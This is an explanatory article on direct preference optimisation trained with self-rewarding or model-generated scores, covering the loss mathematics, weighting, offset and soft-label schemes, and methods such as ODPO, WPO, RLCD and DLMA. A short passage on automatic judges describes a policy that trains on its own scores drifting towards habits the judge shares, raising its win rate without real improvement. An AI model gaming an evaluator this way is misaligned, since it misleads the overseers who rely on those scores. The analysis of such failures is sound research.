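# Self-rewarding signals for weighting synthetic preference data in direct preference optimisation

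## Direct preference optimisation and rewards a model gives itself

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or program has judged better. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already did. RLHF fits a second network, the reward model, to human comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips both steps and runs ordinary gradient descent on the comparisons.

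The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's output above the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better in later controlled comparisons. It also reports that developers still use DPO a lot because it is simple and lets them change the data quickly.

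Collecting comparisons from people is expensive and slow, so some researchers have the model being trained both write the answers and score them. They use the scores to label a pair, discard it, or change how much it counts in training.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose the prompt x is "Why does bread go stale faster in a refrigerator?" A language model generates text by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so running it twice on the same prompt usually gives two different answers. The correct answer, y₁, is that starch recrystallises faster in the cold. The other, y₂, is that the refrigerator dries the bread out. A person reads both and picks y₁. The prompt x, the chosen answer y_w (here y₁) and the rejected answer y_l (here y₂) form a preference pair.

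DPO needs a theory of where such verdicts come from, and it takes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Each answer has a hidden quality score r*(x, y), and the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

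Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

The other ingredient is the goal that RLHF already had, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

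In this formula π is the policy, meaning the language model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy that usually dates from just before preference training. E denotes an average over prompts and over the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the positive number β sets the price of that movement. The problem has an exact solution:

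$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x)·e^(r(x,y)/β) over every possible answer to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. Computing that sum is hopeless in practice, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. Rafailov and colleagues got round the difficulty by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

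$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards for the two bread answers, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for the starch answer and the drying answer and cancels in the subtraction. This leaves only probabilities that can be computed from the two models. The term does not cancel between answers to different prompts, because the scores for an answer about bread and an answer about tax law contain different unknown constants.

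The part of the reward that survives is the implicit reward, and the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair is the margin m:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The subscript θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. The DPO loss is the average, over the dataset D of preference pairs, of the negative log-probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the recorded verdicts:

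$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

For illustration, let β = 0.1. Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the margin m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some updates the log-probability of the starch answer rises from −42 to −40 and that of the drying answer falls from −40 to −45. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.5, the margin is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40.

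Each update raises log π_θ(y_w | x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l | x), with a weight proportional to β·σ(−m). The factor σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 when the margin reaches 0.7, so pairs have less influence as the policy comes to order them as the label does. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor. But the factor doesn't indicate whether the label is right. If the labeller had wrongly picked the drying answer, a policy whose implicit reward favoured the starch answer would have a negative margin on that pair, and the mistaken label would influence the update more than a correct one.

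The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the correct answer's log-probability had gone from −42 to −44 and the other answer's from −40 to −51, the margin would be 0.9 and the loss lower still, at 0.34, even though the correct answer had become less likely. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says that nobody knows its practical effect well.

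### Who writes, who labels, and how much a pair counts

Anyone building a preference dataset has to decide who writes the answers, who labels them, and how much each pair counts in training. These choices are independent, and published work combines them in many ways. Even the first DPO paper included an experiment without human labels, in which a sentiment classifier chose between continuations of film reviews. Yuan, Pang and their co-authors at Meta and New York University later had the policy itself do the labelling.

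| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | How much each pair counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue experiment of Rafailov and colleagues | A large, unidentified language model | People | Equally |
| Film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues | A fine-tuned GPT-2 | A sentiment classifier | Equally |
| UltraFeedback, a public dataset | Several other models | A stronger model | Equally, under plain DPO |
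| Self-rewarding training | The policy | The policy | Equally, after ties are dropped |

Synthetic preference data means preference pairs whose answers, labels or both come from a model. Nearly all preference data in use today fits that definition, so it is usually more informative to ask how the labels were produced. Sometimes neither a person nor a model compares the two answers. Lambert describes two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took every chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and every rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so the label records only which model wrote each answer.

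A self-reward is a score for an answer or a pair, computed from the model being trained or from an earlier version of it. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version of the idea. Its policy, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged the grades and made a preference pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, unless their scores were equal. DPO on those pairs produced the next policy, which repeated the procedure. The first policy had been trained on 3,200 human-written examples and on 1,630 grading examples kept because they agreed with human rankings.

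A self-reward can be computed from the model's probabilities instead of written as a grade. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses only the log-probability of the answer under the current policy, log π_θ(y | x). The implicit reward can also serve as a self-reward once training has moved the policy away from the reference model.

Unlike all of these, a separate reward model has its own parameters, which developers normally fit to human comparisons and then freeze. Labels from people or a stronger model bring in knowledge that the policy may lack. A self-reward changes whenever the policy changes, and it can draw only on what the policy has already learned.

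Plain DPO counts every pair equally, apart from the factor σ(−m) in the gradient. A score can also change how much a pair counts, through a filter, a weight, an offset or a soft label, each of which enters the loss at a different place.

### The attraction and the worry

The most obvious advantage of AI feedback is its low price, which Lambert credits with opening experiments of this kind to people who could never have paid for human labelling. A model can also score answers to any prompt, whereas human labels exist only for prompts that somebody paid to have judged. Rafailov and colleagues closed their paper by asking whether a DPO policy could label its own answers and so make use of unlabelled prompts. Yuan and colleagues argue that a frozen reward model stays only as good as its human data, while a judge that is also the policy might improve as the policy does, though they expect the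 effect to saturate.

Researchers also want on-policy answers, meaning answers that the current policy generated. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compared several training methods and recommended using such answers even when they are not very good. The intuition is that DPO should adjust probabilities among texts the policy would actually produce. The evidence is mixed, since Lambert notes that the recipe with the two Qwen models worked without any on-policy answers. Any benefit comes from who wrote the answers, so people could label them as well. But the policy changes after every round, and a self-reward can score the new answers immediately.

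A model that rewards its own answers may be unable to correct errors it does not detect. Suppose the policy gives the drying explanation a higher probability than the starch explanation because it appears more often in the training text. With log-probability as the self-reward, the drying explanation becomes the chosen answer and DPO makes it more probable. In the next round it wins by a larger margin, and nothing in the loop corrects the error. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, makes the more general point that it is hard to ensure accurate rewards when one model both writes the answers and rewards them.

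Self-rewards can help to the extent that they separate the policy's better answers from its worse ones. This is possible because sampling is random, so the policy may well produce an answer that it then scores poorly. The results of Yuan and colleagues are consistent with this. Their model improved on most kinds of instruction but not on mathematics and logical reasoning, and they concluded that the method mainly helped it make better use of knowledge it already had. More data will not necessarily correct the remaining errors, because consistent mistakes do not average out over many pairs as noise does. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic labels are the reverse.

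### How researchers measure the result

Most of the experiments report a win rate from an automatic judge, usually on AlpacaEval 2. This test has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, compares the trained model's answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The judge outputs a probability that the trained model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model that matches the baseline scores 50%.

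Longer answers inflate this win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be detailed. They correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the win rate if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction covers only length, so any bias the judge has towards lists or a particular tone still affects the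 score.

MT-Bench is smaller, with 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 grades each turn out of 10. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's judgements with those of 58 expert labellers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (81%). Agreement was close to 100% when one model was far better than the other but only about 70% when the two were close, which matters when comparing two versions of DPO. On the deliberately hard pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.57%, not far above chance. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. In the summarisation study by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO's win rate over PPO was 47% with one prompt, 54% with another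 and 58% with human judges.

Researchers also test the self-reward directly, by taking pairs of answers that people have already ranked and counting how often the model's scores put them in the same order. Guessing gives 50%. Yuan and colleagues did this with ranked answers they had held back from training. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, built a benchmark of pairs in which a person had verified that one answer was better, often because the other contained a bug or a false statement. They had the pairs verified because annotators disagree so often on older human preference sets that accuracy tops out between 60% and 70%. A score of 65% on those sets may be nearly as good as the labels allow.

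None of the automatic judges is fully independent of the models it grades. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, and measured how similar each judge's mistakes were to those of each model it graded. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. A policy that trains on its own scores could therefore drift towards habits that the outside judge shares, which would raise its win rate without any improvement a person would notice. A newer judge may not help much,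 since Goel and colleagues also found that different models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

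## How a score can change what DPO learns from a pair

A score can affect DPO training in five ways. Before training, it can be used to label one of the two answers as better or to filter pairs out of the dataset. Both uses work with any DPO program. The other three change the loss that the program minimises. The score can be a weight that multiplies the pair's loss, an offset that the margin has to exceed before the loss becomes small, or a soft label that replaces the certainty that the chosen answer is better with a probability.

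The comparison is easiest if the score is a probability p that the chosen answer is better. A judge may supply p directly, and the Bradley-Terry formula, p = σ(g), converts a reward gap g into p. Suppose the policy has scored two pairs. For the bread question, it gives a probability of 0.95 that the starch explanation is better. For a request to write a birthday message, it has produced two messages of about equal quality and gives one of them 0.55. If the score only chooses labels, DPO treats both pairs identically. A filter that requires at least 0.8 keeps only the bread pair. A weight, an offset or a soft label keeps both pairs and preserves some of the difference between their scores.

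### The push on a pair

The losses below depend on the policy only through the margin m. By the chain rule, a pair's gradient is the derivative of its loss with respect to m, multiplied by the gradient of m with respect to the model's parameters. The gradient of m is the same under every method, so only the derivative of the loss differs. The push on a pair is the negative of this derivative, so it is positive when the update raises the margin.

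| Use of the score | Loss for one pair | Push |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | −log σ(m) | σ(−m) |
| Weight w | −w log σ(m) | wσ(−m) |
| Weight w inside the logistic function | −log σ(wm) | wσ(−wm) |
| Offset δ | −log σ(m − δ) | σ(δ − m) |
| Soft label q | −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m) | q − σ(m) |

A weight on the loss is a constant, so it multiplies the push, and a filter is a weight that can only be 0 or 1. An offset δ shifts the margin, so the push equals that of plain DPO at a margin of m − δ. A weight w inside the logistic function multiplies the margin, and the chain rule also multiplies the push by w. For a soft label, the derivative is −qσ(−m) + (1 − q)σ(m), which simplifies to σ(m) − q because σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m).

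Training with a soft label is equivalent to training on the pair twice, once as labelled with weight q and once with the answers swapped and weight 1 − q. If 100 people compared the two bread answers and 95 picked the starch answer, plain DPO on all 100 choices would give an average push of 0.95 − σ(m). Researchers call the soft-label loss conservative DPO. SPA, a self-rewarding method, applies a version of it to pairs that look mislabelled.

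### Where each method stops

In this example, the weight is 2p − 1, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 1. The soft label is p, and the offset is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for the bread pair and 0.20 for the birthday pair. The table shows the push at the start of training, when the margin m is 0, and once m has reached 2.94.

| Method | Bread, m = 0 | Birthday, m = 0 | Bread, m = 2.94 | Birthday, m = 2.94 |
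|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Weight | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Weight inside | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Offset | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.060 |
| Soft label | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.40 |

At the start of training, weights and soft labels have the same effect, giving the bread pair nine times the push of the birthday pair. The offset creates a much smaller difference between the two pairs, and it pushes both harder than plain DPO does.

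By m = 2.94 the methods have diverged, because a soft label sets a target for the margin. At this margin, the policy's implicit rewards give the starch answer in the bread pair a probability of σ(2.94) = 0.95, matching its label, so the soft label stops pushing the margin up. Above 2.94 it pushes the margin back down. A birthday pair with a margin of 2.94 would get a strong push back towards its own target of 0.20.

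Training still pushes the bread pair at 0.045, and if it continued on that pair alone, the margin would grow without limit, as it would under plain DPO, because the weight sets no target for the margin. Weights matter because pairs share the same parameters. When an update that helps one pair hurts another, the pair with more weight has more influence on the result.

With the offset, the push on the bread pair is still 0.5, the strength at which plain DPO begins. It falls to 0.05 only when the margin reaches 5.89, which corresponds to a probability of 99.7%. An offset equal to the log-odds therefore drives the policy well past the 95% probability given by the score.

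A weight inside the logistic function behaves like an ordinary weight at first, but the push on doubtful pairs fades far more slowly because the weight acts as a separate β for each pair. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β both scales the push and sets the margin at which it fades. In an experiment on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent, the policy barely moved when β was very small, moved furthest from the reference model at β = 0.002, and moved less at 0.01. Kruzhilov explains the pattern by supposing that a pair's margin stops changing once its push drops below some small tolerance.

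With a tolerance of 0.01, the same reasoning gives the bread pair a margin of 4.5 and the birthday pair a margin of 2.2 under an ordinary weight. Under an inside weight, the margins are 5.0 and 22, so the pair scored as nearly a tie ends up with by far the larger margin. With a tolerance of 0.05, neither kind of weight moves the birthday pair. Most DPO runs use each pair only a few times and would never reach a margin of 22, but an inside weight protects less against doubtful labels as training gets longer.

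*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared this inside weight, with w = 2p − 1, against plain DPO and soft labels. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The value of p came from the relative probabilities that the larger PaLM 2-L gave the tokens "(1)" and "(2)" when asked which answer was better, averaged over both orders of the answers. On a dataset of everyday plans, plain DPO won 66.2% of comparisons with GPT-4's plans, soft labels 35.7%, and the inside weight 72.4%. On a set of helpfulness dialogues, the win rates were closer together, at 16.2%, 16.1% and 19.8% respectively. PaLM 2-L also judged these comparisons, so the results show how well each method's answers agreed with the model that supplied the labels.

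Soft labels failed even though the policy trained on them was, on average, the best of the three at predicting which of two answers PaLM 2-L would prefer. The paper's explanation is that matching preference probabilities is a different goal from writing good answers. If mediocre answers are common in the training data, a policy that fits the probabilities exactly may still have a mediocre answer as its most likely output. Plain DPO and the inside weight overshoot the probabilities, which helped in this case.

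The experiment also shows why it is hard to make these comparisons fair. Weights that average 0.5 halve the total update, much like halving the learning rate. AdamW, the usual optimiser, partly cancels a change that affects every pair equally, but not differences between pairs. The inside weight did best at β = 0.3 and plain DPO at β = 0.1, so comparing them at the same β would have favoured one of them.

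The formulas also show a risk in self-rewards. Suppose p is recomputed at every step from the policy's own margin, so that p = σ(m). A soft label then gives a push of zero, because the label already matches the policy's probability. An offset equal to the log-odds is m, so the push stays at 0.5 however large the margin grows. When new answers were labelled in this way during training in the PaLM experiment, the inside weight improved the policy, while plain DPO with hard labels made it worse.

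### Offsets and weights in published methods

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, gave the offset its standard form. They start from the fact that the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each answer's reward and seeing which total is higher. Plain DPO maximises the probability that the chosen answer has the higher total, while their method, ODPO, maximises σ(m − δ), the probability that its total is higher by at least δ.

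They set δ to α times the logarithm of the difference between the two answers' scores, usually with α = 1. The logarithm is negative when the difference is below 1, so δ can be negative. In their film-review experiment, a sentiment classifier gave each continuation a score between 0 and 2. Two continuations with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, which makes δ at most −0.69 and the starting push at most 0.33. A positive and a negative continuation differed by between 1 and 2, which makes the starting push between 0.5 and 0.67. Much of the offset's effect was therefore to reduce the influence of pairs with close scores, as a weight would.

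Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on these reviews with 14 values of β and two random seeds, and measured how positive the output became and how far the model moved from its starting point. They then looked at the Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run beat on both measures. ODPO produced all of these runs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. In a similar test on reducing toxic output from a 2.7-billion-parameter model, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO reduced toxicity nearly as much as ODPO.

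Their third experiment is closer to ordinary alignment work, but its result is weaker. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using offsets from human quality ratings. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of direct comparisons with DPO at five sampling temperatures. Each figure rests on 100 prompts, so chance alone moves it by about five points, and only the 62% stands out. None of the three experiments used a self-reward. DLMA, a later method, uses one, deriving its offset from the policy's probabilities under two opposing prompts.

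An offset can also be the same for every pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes ODPO and SimPO as a single loss with a target margin. In SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, the target is a constant, so it pushes training towards a larger margin on every pair but carries no information about any particular one.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) use the weight 2p − 1 in its ordinary position, outside the logarithm, in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained a small model, with as few as 125 million parameters, on 30% of a human preference dataset and had it label and weight the rest. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on those weighted pairs scored higher with an outside reward model than one trained with human labels for every pair. They ran each setting only once. Because the small annotator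 is a separate model from the policy, the result is evidence more for the weighting formula than for self-reward.

A weight can also shrink as confidence grows. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a reward model to amplify pairs with a small reward gap and damp those with a large one. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, likewise gave more weight to mathematics questions that the policy usually got wrong. They sampled 16 answers to each question and checked them against the known solution. The chosen answer was one of the policy's correct answers, or the reference solution if it had none, and the rejected answer was its most common mistake. They dropped questions that had no wrong answers.

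With Ma and colleagues' settings, the weight is 1 plus one sixteenth of the ratio of wrong to right answers, or 2 if all 16 are wrong. The weight is well above 1 only for questions that the policy nearly always fails. Eight right answers out of 16 give a weight of 1.06, four give 1.19, and one gives 1.94. Ma and colleagues also put the weight inside the logistic function. A weight of 2 therefore doubles the gradient at the start of training, but the gradient falls below that of plain DPO once the margin passes 0.88. The hardest questions thus have more influence than under plain DPO early in training and less later.

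The gains were small, as expected from these numbers. The table shows accuracy after training on 20,000 questions with plain DPO and with weighted DPO. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH500 contains 500 harder problems.

| Model | MATH500, DPO | MATH500, weighted | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 24.8% | 25.6% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 55.8% | 57.6% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
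| GLM4-9B-Chat | 46.2% | 47.2% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

The largest gain, 1.8 points, is nine questions out of 500. The researchers also added the weights to three other preference losses. Across the 12 combinations of model and loss, accuracy on MATH500 rose in eight, stayed the same in two and fell in two. The differences are too small to establish much about any single combination. The method also needs a known solution to every question, so it is a way of weighting by self-measured difficulty, not a self-reward for quality.

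### Weights that measure probability instead of quality

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each pair's loss by the probability of its chosen answer times the probability of its rejected answer, both under the current policy. This weight is meant to correct for the use of answers that other models wrote, and it contains no judgement of quality. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues imagined drawing pairs of answers from the current policy and keeping only those already labelled in the dataset. Each pair would then turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities, so weighting the loss by that product has the same effect without any sampling.

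The probability of a whole answer is tiny and depends heavily on its length, so WPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It also divides each token's probability by the expected probability of a token sampled from the policy. If the policy splits its probability evenly among four possible next tokens, both values are 0.25 and the ratio is 1. Answers typical of the policy get weights near 1, even on prompts where it is unsure what to write, and answers in a style unlike the policy's get lower weights. The weights change as the policy changes, but WPO treats them as constants when computing the gradient.

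Swapping the chosen and rejected answers leaves a WPO weight unchanged, so the weight contains no information about which answer is better. If a labeller had wrongly preferred the drying explanation for stale bread, and both explanations were typical of the policy, WPO would give the mislabelled pair full weight. A quality weight such as 2p − 1 would be small for that pair if the scorer were unsure. The two kinds of weight address different problems, and a training run could multiply them to use both.

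Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with five random seeds per setting. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with WPO for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. When the dataset also included the policy's own answers, Llama's gain over DPO shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6, though Mistral's stayed at about 4. Most of the benefit came from weighting by the rejected answer's probability, which on its own did about as well as the full method. Weighting only by the chosen answer's probability was usually worse than plain DPO.

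*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a proper correction would divide the current policy's probability of an answer by that of the model that wrote it. WPO leaves out the denominator, which is right only if the original model found all answers equally likely. The paper still reports that WPO consistently beat DPO in its experiments. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, found no such advantage when they trained a 300-million-parameter speech model to prefer real recordings to its own output, the kind of mismatch WPO is meant to handle. The word error rate, the share of words that came out wrong, was 3.87% before training, 4.59% after DPO and 4.81% after WPO.

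WPO has little to correct in preference data that the policy has just written itself. By design, its weights start close to 1, and they matter only as the policy drifts from those answers during training.

### Why calibration matters

A score is calibrated if its probabilities are accurate, so that among pairs scored 0.95, the chosen answer is better 95% of the time. Calibration hardly matters when a score only chooses labels, because the label depends only on which side of 0.5 p falls, and scores of 0.98 and 0.61 produce the same one. A filter that keeps the top 30% of pairs only needs the scores to be in the right order. Calibration matters more for weights, offsets and soft labels, because they use the score's actual value.

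Language models' own probabilities are often badly calibrated. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a judge's probabilities with outcomes on 490 pairs. Where the token probabilities favoured one answer by 0.98 on average, that answer won only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to write out a probability reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12.

An error of that size affects the three methods differently. The weight 2p − 1 would be 0.96 instead of 0.22, so the pair would count more than four times as much as it should. A soft label would set a target margin of 3.89 instead of 0.45, and an offset would be too large by the same amount. If the judge is equally overconfident about every pair, weights and soft labels are all close to 1, and training becomes something like plain DPO. With offsets, however, every pair, including the mislabelled ones, gets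 a push of at least 0.5 until its margin reaches 3.89, so an overconfident offset can do more damage than having no score at all. The logarithm in ODPO limits this damage by compressing large gaps.

A formula alone cannot fix this problem. Afzali and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the weight lies between 0 and 1, although they describe the weight as well calibrated. Their annotator is more likely to be calibrated because they fitted it to human verdicts. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids numerical scores by having an annotator judge which of two pairs shows the clearer preference. The reward gap in the pair with the weaker preference then becomes the minimum gap for the other pair.

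Training may also distort the self-reward scores. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning worsened its calibration. The rejected answers in that DPO run were random wrong labels or empty strings, so the effect may differ for pairs of realistic answers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that fine-tuning can substantially reduce a judge's calibration error, but this took 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, or 50,000 with one label each.

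## Scores from a pair of opposing prompts

Direct Large Model Alignment (DLMA) computes an offset for each preference pair from the policy's own probabilities, so it needs neither human labels nor a separate reward model. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, with experiments mainly on Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The policy first answers each question twice, once under a prompt for good behaviour and once under a prompt for bad behaviour. DLMA then computes the policy's probability of each answer under each prompt and combines the four values into a score. DPO trains the policy on the pair, with the score as the offset.

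### Answering under opposing prompts

The first step comes from an earlier method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD). Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) designed it to fix a weakness of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model writes two answers to the same prompt and then judges which is better. The two answers are often about equally good, so the model's judgement is mostly noise. In one of their examples, both answers went along with a user who wanted to smear somebody, and the model still gave one of them a 58% chance of being better.

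RLCD makes the two answers differ on purpose by adding a short description in brackets just before the model's answer, such as "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" in the positive prompt and "illegal, unethical, toxic response" in the negative one. The answer to the positive prompt automatically becomes the chosen answer and the other the rejected one. The training pair keeps only the user's original question, so the policy learns to behave as if the positive description were always there.

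Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible. If the positive prompt were a page of formal instructions and the negative one a single casual line, the answers would also differ in tone and length, and training would reward those differences along with the intended one.

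The RLCD experiments trained a preference model on the pairs and then used PPO to train LLaMA-7B. When LLaMA-7B also wrote the pairs, GPT-4 preferred RLCD's output to RLAIF's in 84.8% of comparisons on harmlessness and 85.4% on helpfulness. When a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the pairs, the figures fell to 60.3% on harmlessness and 47.8% on helpfulness.

The automatic labels are sometimes wrong, because a model may not follow its instructions or may happen to write a poor answer under the positive prompt. Yang and colleagues tried having the model reread each pair and relabel it. At 7 billion parameters, this made the results much worse, and GPT-4 preferred the version without relabelling in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons and 86.3% of helpfulness comparisons. The model of this size was better at writing a good and a bad answer on request than at telling them apart afterwards. At 30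 billion parameters, the two versions were about equal, with GPT-4 preferring the one without relabelling in 54.6% of harmlessness comparisons and 47.3% of helpfulness comparisons.

DLMA uses RLCD's prompts in its main experiments but checks the pairs with probabilities instead of a written verdict. Liu and colleagues point out that the rejected answer only has to be worse than the chosen one, not harmful, so the method can also work on a model that already behaves fairly well.

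### Computing the score

Let x be the user's question, p₊ and p₋ the positive and negative prompts, y_w the answer written under p₊, and y_l the answer written under p₋. The contrastive-prompt score of the pair is

$$R = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_w \mid p_-, x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_l \mid p_-, x)}$$

where π is the policy before DPO training starts. Suppose y_w has a log-probability of −60 under the positive prompt and −72 under the negative one. The first term is 12. If y_l has −90 and −75, the second term is −15, and R is 27. The model doesn't generate any new text for this. It only reads each answer twice, once after each prompt, and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens.

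Liu and colleagues justify the formula with an assumption about single tokens. Imagine that a user has written "I hate my teacher" and the model's answer so far is "That is". The next token might be "good" or "not". "Not" leads towards a safer answer and should be more likely under the positive prompt, while "good" should be more likely under the negative one. Their assumption turns this intuition into an equation. For any quality, such as harmlessness, there is a pair of prompts for which

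$$P(\text{adding token } t \text{ improves the answer}) = \frac{\pi(t \mid p_+)}{\pi(t \mid p_+) + \pi(t \mid p_-)}$$

with both probabilities also depending on the question and the answer so far. If "not" has a probability of 0.3 under the positive prompt and 0.1 under the negative one, adding it improves the answer with a probability of exactly 0.75.

The rest is algebra. The Bradley-Terry model also expresses the left side through rewards, one for the answer with the new token and one for the answer without it. Setting the two expressions equal gives

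$$\log \frac{\pi(t \mid p_+)}{\pi(t \mid p_-)} = r(\text{with } t) - r(\text{without } t)$$

Adding this up over the whole answer cancels every intermediate reward, leaving the reward of the finished answer minus the reward of an empty one. The empty answer's reward is the same for y_w and y_l, so it cancels too, and R equals the difference between their rewards.

The weak point is the assumption, which Liu and colleagues say may be "a little strong". In their wording, the two probabilities are only correlated, but the derivation requires them to be equal for every token. It also requires the prompts actually used to make the equation true, whereas the assumption only says that such prompts exist. The result for a whole answer follows almost immediately from the equation for one token, so the derivation adds little support beyond the original intuition.

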